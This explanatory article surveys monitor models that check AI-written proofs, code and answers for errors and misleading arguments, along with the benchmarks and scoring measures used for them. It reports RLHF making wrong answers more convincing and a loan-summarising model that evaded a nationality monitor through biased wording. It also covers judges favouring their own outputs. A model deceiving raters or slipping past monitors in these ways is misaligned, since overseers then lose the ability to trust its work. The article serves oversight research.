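# Monitoring models that detect errors and misleading arguments, and the datasets used to train and test them

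## What a monitoring model does and the two kinds of fault it looks for

A monitoring model, or monitor, is a language model that reads what another model has written and judges whether it is sound. Some monitors return only that judgement, while others also mark the step that fails or explain what is wrong. Researchers build monitors because language models write proofs, programs and long technical answers that the people relying on them often cannot check in full.

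A monitor looks for two kinds of fault. An outright error is a demonstrably wrong statement, step or piece of code, such as a false line in a proof or a bug in a program. A misleading argument leads its reader to accept a conclusion that its reasons do not support, which can happen even if every sentence in it is true.

### Why people need help with checking

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), human review breaks down when a system works faster than a person can review its output or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Software development is an example of the first problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), who propose auditing how well AI researchers understand their own projects, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had grown while human review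 comments per line had fallen. They argue that the volume of code could overwhelm reviewers long before models write anything that experts cannot understand.

A lack of knowledge is harder to fix than a lack of time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people without medical training want reliable medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much outdated and debunked material, and the people have no straightforward way to tell which of these an answer is based on. More time would not help them much, whereas a hurried programmer could find most of the bugs with a free week.

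Mistakes that people miss also matter while a model is being trained. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. First, people rate a set of the model's answers. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those ratings, and adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

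Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that this procedure tends to blur. *R*\* is what the developer wants, for instance that the answer is correct. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the rating that a person gives under a time limit, and *R*<sup>train</sup> is the reward model's approximation of that rating. The developer cares about *R*\*, but training raises *R*<sup>train</sup>, which inherits the weaknesses of the human raters. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and the raters recognise 70 of them. The other 30 earn the same approval as correct answers, so training encourages the model to produce more answers like them. People tend to overlook subtle errors and to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and the experiments by Wen and colleagues gave evidence that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny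 and colleagues (2024) trained a critic of computer code called CriticGPT. They treat the limits of human evaluation as a fundamental limit on RLHF.

Scalable oversight usually refers to methods that help people assess work they could not assess alone. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues later defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A method that helps the busy programmer, who fits the older definition, may do little for the patients without a doctor, who fit the newer one.

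*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes three families of method. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In debate, two models argue over the answer in front of a judge. In a prover–verifier game, a capable model writes solutions that a weaker but trusted model must be able to check. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, so the evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from experiments.

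### Critics, verifiers, judges and labels

A critic is a monitor that writes out the problems it finds. A verifier is a monitor that accepts or rejects a solution or proof, with or without giving reasons. The judge makes the final decision, with or without a monitor's help, and is either a person or a weaker model that people have grounds to trust.

Researchers check a monitor's answer against a ground-truth label, which is a judgement, usually by experts, of whether the text is sound or flawed. A fuller label also records where the flaw is and why it is a flaw, which takes time and expertise that ordinary reviewers lack. Recchia and colleagues observe that earlier studies mostly measured whether a judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution, with far less attention to whether the judge had found the real problem. A judge who rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary gap is right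 by luck, so there is little reason to expect the judge to be right about the next proof.

### One answer in three versions

An invented example shows how the two kinds of fault differ. A town council installed cameras at ten road junctions and asks a language model whether they reduced crashes. The town's records cover those ten junctions and forty others without cameras. A sound answer might read:

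> Crashes fell by 25 per cent both at the ten junctions with cameras, from 80 to 60, and at the forty without, from 320 to 240. The records contain no evidence that the cameras made a difference.

With an outright error, the answer changes to this:

> Crashes at the ten junctions with cameras fell from 80 to 60, or by 25 per cent. Crashes at the forty junctions without cameras fell from 320 to 240, or by 15 per cent. The cameras appear to have made a difference.

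And here is a misleading version:

> The council installed the cameras in January. Over the following year, crashes at those ten junctions fell from 80 to 60, or by 25 per cent. Forty junctions still have no camera.

A monitor that checks each sentence against the records will catch the figure of 15 per cent, since a fall of 80 from 320 is 25 per cent. The same monitor will pass the misleading version, because the date, both counts and the percentage are right, and forty junctions do lack a camera. Yet a councillor who asked whether the cameras worked will take this version as a yes, and probably as a case for buying forty more. The fault is a missing comparison, which the monitor can't find by checking each sentence.

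The misleading version leaves the conclusion to the reader, so to catch the fault, a monitor has to predict what the reader will conclude and then test whether the stated reasons support it. This would be easier if the answer ended with "so the cameras reduced crashes", because the monitor could then mark that sentence as unsupported. Access to the records helps, because they contain the omitted figures. Even without the records, a monitor could object that the answer leaves out junctions without cameras.

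Research on automated fact-checking has run into the same problem. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) calls content "misleading" when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. The paper criticises systems that translate a claim into formal logic and test whether it follows from verified facts. For example, if it is verified that tariffs for France will go up 10 per cent, such a system will accept the claim that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10 per cent, because in standard logic a statement A entails "A or B" for any B. People who read that claim infer that other countries may well face a rise, which the verified facts don't support.

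Chan and colleagues built five derivations of this sort by hand and ran no experiments on working systems. They show that a logically sound claim can mislead, but they do not estimate how often this happens in the text that fact-checkers encounter.

The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) accepts that the objection identifies a real limit of formal methods. It treats soundness as a semantic property, which concerns what the words mean, and misleadingness as a pragmatic one, which depends on what a reader infers from them. It adds that splitting a text into single claims may preserve the truth of each claim but lose what the whole text implied. The objection is weaker for arithmetic claims. VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against company filings with a logic solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with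 it accepted between 6 and 92. That kind of formal checking would immediately reject the 15 per cent in the council's answer.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of television episodes and books into events, shuffled the events, and had a language model retell them as though they had happened in the new order. The events stay the same, but their apparent causes change. If a quarrel comes after a break-up in the original but before it in the retelling, the reader will blame the quarrel for the break-up. The paper's benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 cases, each with several misleading retellings.

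Zheng and colleagues then had existing checkers score both the correct summaries and the retellings. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct text above a randomly chosen misleading one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. FactScore, which breaks a text into small facts and verifies each separately, reached 50.45 per cent. GPT-4o mini, the model FactScore ran on, reached 64.23 per cent when it assessed the whole text at once, and no other checker they tested scored higher. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what stronger models can do. FactScore's failure is more informative because it comes from the method, which never compares one fact with another and so cannot detect that they are in the wrong order.

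### Mistakes and deceit

The text could mislead the council even if nobody meant it to. The model may have left out the forty junctions because it overlooked them, because human raters had rewarded confident answers, or because it was pursuing an aim that a new order for cameras would serve, but the text would be the same in each case.

Definitions of deception depend on the speaker's state of mind. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) defines deception as A trying to make B believe a proposition that A believes is false. A's words need not be false. Suppose Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. Her answer is true, but it is deceptive if she also saw Jim leave and honest if she did not, so a transcript of the conversation would not show whether she deceived Bob.

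The problem is worse for language models because it is unclear what they believe or want. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They contrast it with the camouflage of a stick insect, which fools predators without the insect intending to. In one of their cases, a model that summarised loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summaries. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a learned reflex, since the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation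 could settle it. That would require varying the model's situation and observing how its behaviour changed, which cannot be done with a single finished text.

Experiments on human deception suggest the same. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested a language model on identifying deceptive texts, and the model's stated reasons showed that it attended more to factual correctness than to the writer's intent. It often cited an honest tone or a coherent story when it passed a deceptive text, and its most common reason for flagging a truthful one was that the text misrepresented facts or science.

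A monitor that sees only the text can therefore judge its likely effect on a reader, but has no sound basis for judging the author's intent. The effect is usually enough for a judge who must decide whether to accept an answer, since the council will waste its money on cameras whether or not the author meant to mislead. Intent matters more to the model's developer. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary training can probably reduce a habit such as flattery, because developers can measure it from behaviour, whereas a model that deceives strategically might interfere with the measurement.

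### The first trained critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, was an early attempt to train models as critics. The researchers worried that a model might learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator and exploit that person's biases. Their remedy depends on a bug being easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out than to find. If this holds, people can train a critic on a task they can check, then use it on work they would struggle to check alone.

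They chose a modest task, summarizing one aspect of a passage, and collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages. They trained models on examples written by people to write summaries, say whether a summary contained a flaw, describe the flaw, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. In one example, the question was about the setting of a story, and the answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

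In the main experiment, paid reviewers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. The reviewers with critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of the summaries that the model itself had written, compared with 54 per cent for reviewers working alone.

Those figures have a weakness, because reviewers who see eight objections may accept some that are wrong. Saunders and colleagues tested for this with summaries in which a person had hidden a flaw and written down what it was. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time without critiques and 45 per cent with them. The share of critiques that the summary's author considered valid fell only slightly, from 73 to 71 per cent. The critiques therefore helped reviewers find real flaws, although reviewers who had them still missed more than half of the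 hidden ones.

Saunders and colleagues called these summaries "misleading" because their writers intended to mislead. The hidden flaw could be a plain misstatement, so the 45 per cent does not measure how often critics catch misleading arguments in the sense of the camera example. The task was also easy, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the study. The experiment shows that a critic can make up for limited attention, but it did not test whether a critic can make up for missing knowledge.

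The study also found that the models were better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not include in their critiques. A judge who sees only the critique cannot use that knowledge.

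## What the monitor is given and what it returns

A monitor's designer decides what the monitor can read and what form its answer takes. Both choices limit which faults it can find, however strong the underlying model is.

### What the monitor reads

At a minimum, a monitor receives a question and a bare answer. If the answer is a number, the monitor can check it only by solving the problem itself, so it is of little help on problems it can't solve. Written reasoning gives it individual steps to check, but can also mislead it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, examined flawed competition proofs that models had accepted. In one case, the verifier repeated the proof's invalid step in its own analysis and approved it. In another, it made up a justification that the proof lacked and treated the gap as filled. Both failures were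 common in all the models they studied. One of their remedies makes use of the tendency to fill gaps. The prompt asks the verifier to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

A developer can also withhold the reasoning from the monitor. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one language model labelled images and short texts, and a critic estimated how likely each label was to be wrong. Critics that were given only the label and reasoned from scratch did best on four of six datasets. They were compared with several alternatives, including critics that were also shown the first model's reasoning. This result may not carry over to proofs, where the monitor has to check the reasoning itself.

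A reference solution gives the monitor something to compare the answer with. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, supplies one to the verifier that grades proofs. A monitor could reject a valid proof for taking a different route from the reference, so the verifier's prompt includes a warning that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution. References exist only for problems that someone has already solved, so they are useful for scoring models on known problems but can't help to check a new result.

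Tools let a monitor collect evidence that is missing from the text it is given. Suppose a function expects a distance in metres, and another file passes it a distance in feet. A monitor that reads only the function will see nothing wrong. A monitor that can search the repository can find the faulty call, and one that can run the code can observe the wrong result. OpenAI's code reviewer can do both. But a successful run shows only that the code worked on the inputs the monitor tried.

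In mathematics, the verifier in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) can search the web for the definitions that a proof cites. Expert reports on the proofs it was grading were online, so the researchers had to block two websites and audit the pages it visited.

### What the monitor returns

A verdict alone is enough for filtering, because a developer can generate solutions until the monitor accepts one, and nobody has to read the rejected ones. But a judge who disagrees with the verdict has nothing else to examine.

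A score doesn't show where an error is, but it lets people with limited time start with the most suspicious answers. Some of the critics that Lin and colleagues tested returned a probability of error, and others returned a level from 1 to 5. Five levels produce many ties, so when a level contained more cases than people had time to review, the researchers picked among them at random. When they could read a model's internal probabilities, they asked it whether the label contained an error and computed *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)). A model that assigns 0.3 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" gives a score of 0.75.

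Some monitors return the first wrong step, so the judge knows where to look. Kong and colleagues object that the earliest error is often not the one that matters. One of their examples is a proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, where the proof goes from "any shortest curve must be a circle" to "the circle is the shortest" without showing that a shortest curve exists. A monitor that reports only the first error would return step 5, and the judge might correct the sign and accept the proof. The experts who annotated the benchmark therefore recorded the first fatal error separately from the recoverable errors before it.

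A monitor can instead label every step. Human annotators did this for Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems. A step that relies on an earlier error is labeled wrong, so one error near the start can make most of the steps in a solution wrong. The labels show how much of a solution is affected by errors, but a judge can't tell from the number of wrong steps how many separate mistakes there are.

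Marking incorrect steps works badly for misleading arguments. Every sentence in the misleading answer about the traffic cameras was true, so a monitor that only labels sentences has nothing to mark. The monitor has to write an explanation saying that the answer leaves out the comparison with the other junctions.

Explanations also help identify verdicts that are right by luck. Kong and colleagues scored eleven models on 888 proofs, first on the verdict alone and then on both the verdict and whether the explanation matched the experts'. The average score on flawed proofs was 12.3 points lower when explanations counted. Models still got half credit for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so stricter marking would have lowered the score further. But somebody has to read each explanation and decide whether it is right.

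### Whole answers and single steps

A monitor that reads a whole solution at once can check how its parts fit together but may miss details. Checking one step at a time makes it examine each step closely, but it may lose the context. Barkallah and colleagues compared these approaches on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini as the monitor. It did worst when given only the problem and a single step, because it could not check whether earlier lines justified the step or already contained an error.

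The monitor did better when it was shown the whole solution and judged one step at a time. Its objections were then correct more often than those of a monitor that judged the whole solution in one call, but it missed more errors. It needed six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the other monitor found in one.

Larger pieces worked better in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). One of their methods shows the monitor the complete solution but tells it to check only a chunk of a few lines. This found more errors than a single reading of the whole solution. Their most efficient method has the monitor check the whole solution first and, if it finds no error, check the halves and then the quarters. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a solution with an obvious error needs only one.

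Huang and colleagues scored the monitor by the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions it rejects and the share of sound solutions it accepts. With GPT-5-mini, a single reading scored 0.78, the halving method 0.85 and twelve full readings 0.87. The halving method used about a fifth as many tokens as the twelve readings.

The wording of the instructions also affects how strict a monitor is. Naik and colleagues tried a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading of the whole proof, and it made models reject many sound proofs. They report that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3 per cent. They suspect that the models objected to local gaps that the rest of the proof resolved. Monitors that paid close attention to steps objected too rarely in one study and too often in the other, so a developer can't predict a monitor's strictness from the size of the pieces it checks.

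### Rewriting a proof before checking it

Pseudo-formalization, the method of Barkallah and colleagues, divides a proof by its logic instead of its layout. It is modeled on formal proofs, in which every statement has one exact meaning and every lemma declares its assumptions, so a computer can check each part. But translating research mathematics into a formal language such as Lean can take experts months or years. Pseudo-formalization keeps the structure of a formal proof but leaves the content in ordinary mathematical prose.

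The rewritten proof is a series of modules (*P*, *c*, *π*), where *P* is the set of premises, *c* the conclusion, and *π* the argument that leads from one to the other. Each module also declares which other modules it relies on, and these links may not form a circle. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, under instructions not to repair any flaw. It then compares the new version with the original and corrects discrepancies.
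2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module itself, any premises that carry over from the surrounding argument, and the statements of the results that the module uses, which it assumes to be true.
3. A further call to the model, the calibrator, reads all the objections, discards those too minor for the chosen standard, and gives the final answer.

In one competition solution, an early result showed that a set *S* could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of *S* had the same sign. But the set {1, −2} satisfies the early result and has members of both signs. The rewritten module placed the early result next to the argument that misused it, and the verifier caught the error.

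In theory, smaller modules should also help because they keep the input to each check short, and language models tend to perform worse as their input grows. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if no premise, conclusion or argument is longer than *L* characters, and modules are nested at most *D* levels deep, then each check needs an input of at most a constant times *L*(*L* + *D* + 1), however long the whole proof is.

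The hardest test used 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 as the verifier found 66 per cent of these errors (its recall), and roughly 77 per cent of its objections matched something the mathematicians had reported (its precision). When it read the original proofs instead, its recall was 54 per cent and its precision 76 per cent. These figures are tentative because the difference in recall amounts to about three errors, and GPT-5.5 itself matched the objections to the mathematicians' reports.

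The advantage also held with GPT-5.4 mini on a larger set of 100 mathematics papers containing errors that their authors later corrected. But even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40 per cent of the known errors.

It is less clear which part of the procedure produced the improvement. On Hard2Verify, the rewritten proofs gave better results than the originals even when the model checked each one in a single call. When the researchers stopped the calibrator from questioning the objections, the procedure performed worse than a direct reading. But besides discarding weak objections, the calibrator regraded the original steps and could report errors that the module checks had missed, so some of the improvement may come from this second look at the solution.

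### Rejecting a proof if any pass finds an error

A monitor's answers vary from run to run, so it may miss an error on one run and catch it on the next. Pessimistic verification therefore runs the monitor *k* times and accepts a proof only if all *k* runs accept it.

Suppose that one pass catches a flawed proof with probability *c* and wrongly flags a sound proof with probability *f*. If *k* passes were independent and the monitor flagged a proof whenever any pass did, it would flag 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup> of flawed proofs (the catch rate) and 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup> of sound proofs (the false alarm rate). With *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, going from one pass to eight would raise the catch rate from 50 to 99.6 per cent and the false alarm rate from 5 to 33.7 per cent.

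Majority voting does not have this effect. If each pass has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, most passes will usually approve the proof, no matter how many passes are run. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule improved steadily with more passes.

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on expert annotations and measured the effect of eight passes on 94 proofs kept out of the training data. The last column below shows what the single-pass rates would imply if the passes were independent.

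| | One pass | Eight passes, measured | Eight passes, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs caught | 77.0% | 85.0% | almost 100% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | about 19% |

Eight passes helped much less than independence would imply, and also did much less harm. The passes must largely have repeated one another's judgements.

The percentages after eight passes match 27 of 34 sound proofs accepted and 51 of 60 flawed proofs caught, for a total of 94 proofs. The single-pass percentages don't match any whole number of proofs, and Kong and colleagues normally average several responses, so these are probably averages over repeated runs. If so, a single pass accepted 27.7 of the 34 sound proofs on average, and all eight passes accepted 27, so very few sound proofs can have received mixed verdicts. A single pass caught about 46 of the flawed proofs on average, and the eight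 together caught 51, leaving nine that every pass accepted.

The formulas fail here because they assume that all sound proofs are equally likely to pass and all flawed proofs equally likely to fail. But the verifier seems to have accepted most sound proofs nearly every time and rejected a few nearly every time. Running it more often would probably do little to help it catch the nine flawed proofs that it always accepted. The sample is also so small that changing the verdict on one sound proof moves the acceptance rate by about three percentage points.

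Varying the instructions may help more than repeating them. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that direct a verifier to different kinds of fault. GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors with a set of 12 prompts, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. But individual prompts flagged up to 37.3 per cent of sound proofs, so the researchers could not reject a proof on a single objection. For grading, they built another ensemble, which runs 12 checks and accepts a proof if it passes at least eight.

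False alarms are also less common than the figures suggest if the labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the annotators had marked as correct but the pessimistic method had rejected. They judged that eight of ten rejections by Gemini 3 Pro Preview identified a critical error the annotators had missed, but that 18 of 20 rejections by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B were baseless. Extra passes therefore look safer with a strong monitor than with a weak one.

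### Whether the monitor should be a different model

If one model keeps repeating its own judgements, a developer might use a different model as the monitor. One reason to do so is that models favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did.

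A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so the comparison with other judges is important. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate bias from quality. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids much of the problem by considering only wrong answers. Six models checked their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had produced them. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own, even after the analysis adjusted for how readily the verifiers accepted each model's errors. This need not be favouritism, since a model that misreads an image once may well misread it again.

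A monitor's judgment also depends on where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to assess code and the use of software tools. The models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that the action was its own did not have this effect. A developer can therefore remove some of the bias by starting a new conversation for each check. The finding also suggests that tests using stored examples may overstate how well an agent will monitor its own work.

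In the broadest comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured how much a verifier improves on the solver's own accuracy. If the solver is right 60 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the solutions the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the verifier came from another family of models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may differ for the strongest models of 2026.

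Lin and colleagues also usually got their best results when the critic and the annotator were different models, although self-criticism was nearly as good on most datasets.

A different model may still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how much independent evidence a panel of nine judges provides. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, then *k* judges are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may be mislabelled, in which case judges that answered correctly would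 be counted as wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies also doesn't seem to help much. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. This does not contradict Lu and colleagues, because they measured whether a verifier accepts a solver's wrong answers, while this study measured whether several judges make the same mistakes about which responses are better. A monitor from another family can check a model better than the model can check itself, even if adding a second monitor from a third family helps little.

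*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The judge therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. The paper recommends measuring error rates for each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers. Developers can then choose the monitor that catches most of the model's mistakes, whichever company made the monitor.

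## How a monitor's performance is measured

Anyone who chooses a monitor by its error rates has to count two kinds of mistake, because a monitor can pass a flawed answer or flag a sound one. Measures of a monitor's verdicts start from four counts:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | *a* (caught) | *b* (missed) |
| Sound answer | *c* (false alarm) | *d* (rightly passed) |

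The common measures combine these counts in different ways:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | Share of flawed answers that the monitor flags |
| Miss rate | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | Share of flawed answers that it passes |
| False alarm rate | *c* / (*c* + *d*) | Share of sound answers that it flags |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | Share of its flags that are right |
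| F1 | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | Harmonic mean of precision and catch rate |
| Balanced F1 | 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*) | Harmonic mean of the catch rate *C* and the share of sound answers passed, *S* = *d* / (*c* + *d*) |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flawed answers a monitor catches and the share of sound answers it passes. The harmonic mean of *x* and *y* is 2*xy* / (*x* + *y*), which is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average is. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of flawed answers but passes only 10 per cent of sound ones has a balanced F1 of 18 per cent, although its two rates average 50 per cent. Kong and colleagues use balanced F1 as the main score for verifiers in AdvancedMathBench.

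Every figure also depends on what the experts count as flawed. When Kong and colleagues grade explanations, they treat a proof as correct only if the experts recorded no error in it, so a verifier gets no credit for accepting a proof with one slip of notation. Recchia and colleagues kept only the sentences that most of their experts had labelled one way or the other, which left 1,813 of 2,282 sentences in their surgery dataset. Scores on such a set measure performance on clear cases, but a monitor in use will also have to handle unclear ones.

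### Which answers count as positive

Papers often report true and false positives, but they differ in what they count as positive. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that look for misbehaviour and treats misbehaviour as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. Recchia and colleagues treat correct solutions as positive, so a false positive is a missed flaw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic makes a positive prediction when it agrees with the model proposing an answer, so a false positive is an endorsement of a wrong answer.

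Kong and colleagues use "false positive" in two senses. In their analysis of errors, it means an invalid proof that the verifier accepted. In their instructions for grading explanations, it means an objection that the experts' notes do not support. Their "true negative rate" is what this reference calls the catch rate.

The choice of positive class also changes F1. GPQA Diamond Plus, a dataset from Recchia and colleagues, has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to science questions. Suppose a monitor labels all of them correct. If "correct" is the positive class, the monitor finds every positive and half of its positive verdicts are right, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. If "flawed" is the positive class, its F1 is 0.

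A useful monitor can score lower than one that accepts every solution. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of those flawed solutions but accepted only 40 per cent of the correct ones would have an F1 of 0.55, with "correct" as the positive class.

The F1 of a monitor that passes everything also varies with the mix of correct and flawed answers. It is 0.44 on a medical dataset with 62 correct and 160 flawed solutions, and 0.81 on the 1,813 surgery sentences, of which 1,245 are correct. An F1 of 0.80 would therefore be far better than passing everything on the medical dataset, but slightly worse on the surgery sentences. Balanced F1 avoids this problem because a monitor that passes everything or flags everything scores 0 regardless of the mix.

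### Base rates

The base rate is the share of flawed answers among those the monitor checks. Benchmark designers choose this share and often set it at half. Yang and colleagues, for example, paired each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response. In deployment, the base rate depends on the model that writes the answers and on how hard the questions are.

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting caught 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench and accepted 78.9 per cent of the valid ones. The table shows what those rates imply for 1,000 proofs.

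| | 100 invalid | 500 invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs flagged | 73 | 367 |
| Valid proofs flagged | 190 | 106 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 78% |
| Share of passed proofs that are invalid | 3.6% | 25% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns. If π is the base rate, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then precision is π*C* / (π*C* + (1 − π)*F*), which falls as flawed answers become rarer. With ten invalid proofs in 1,000, about 3 per cent of the flags would be right, and a person who reads every flagged proof would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

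A developer who keeps the passed proofs and discards the flagged ones cares about how many of the kept proofs are invalid. When 100 of 1,000 proofs are invalid, the monitor reduces the invalid share from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent, but the developer also loses 190 good proofs. This may be a reasonable trade if new proofs are easy to generate.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when flaws are rare. With 100 invalid proofs in 1,000, the monitor in the table is right 78 per cent of the time, while one that accepts every proof is right 90 per cent of the time. F1 also changes with the base rate. With invalid proofs as the positive class, it is 0.40 in the left column and 0.75 in the right, while balanced F1 is 0.76 in both.

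These calculations assume that the monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same outside the benchmark, which they may not. Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were trivial for a verifier to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. A monitor may do better on a more ordinary collection of proofs, so a developer needs to re-estimate both rates on a sample from the setting where the monitor will be used.

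### Thresholds and the ROC curve

If a monitor returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. In the invented example below, a monitor gives each of 1,000 answers a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and 100 of the answers are flawed.

| Flag scores of at least | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Precision | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 69% | 0.57 |
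| 0.5 | 70 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 34% | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 90 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 18% | 0.68 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold by plotting the catch rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The three rows give the points (2%, 40%), (15%, 70%) and (45%, 90%). A very high threshold flags nothing, which gives (0%, 0%), and a threshold of zero flags everything, which gives (100%, 100%). Random guessing produces the straight line between those corners. The area under the curve is the AUC-ROC, which Zheng and colleagues used to test checkers on misleading retellings.

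Balanced F1 is highest at the threshold of 0.5, but that might be the wrong choice. A reviewer with time to read 60 answers a week would want the threshold of 0.8, which produces 58 flags. If a missed flaw could injure someone and a second check costs a few pence, 0.2 would be better. AUC-ROC has a similar weakness because it averages over the whole curve, most of which is irrelevant to a team that can tolerate false alarms on only 2 per cent of sound answers.

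A monitor that gives only verdicts yields one miss rate and one false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models this way, and those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how readily they object, which a developer could change with a different prompt, rather than from how well they tell flawed answers from sound ones.

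A developer can get a rough score from a verdict-only monitor by running it several times and counting the runs that flag a problem. Pessimistic verification sets a stricter threshold on that score than majority voting does. Plotting the results at every possible threshold could show whether a new rule had improved the monitor or only made it stricter.

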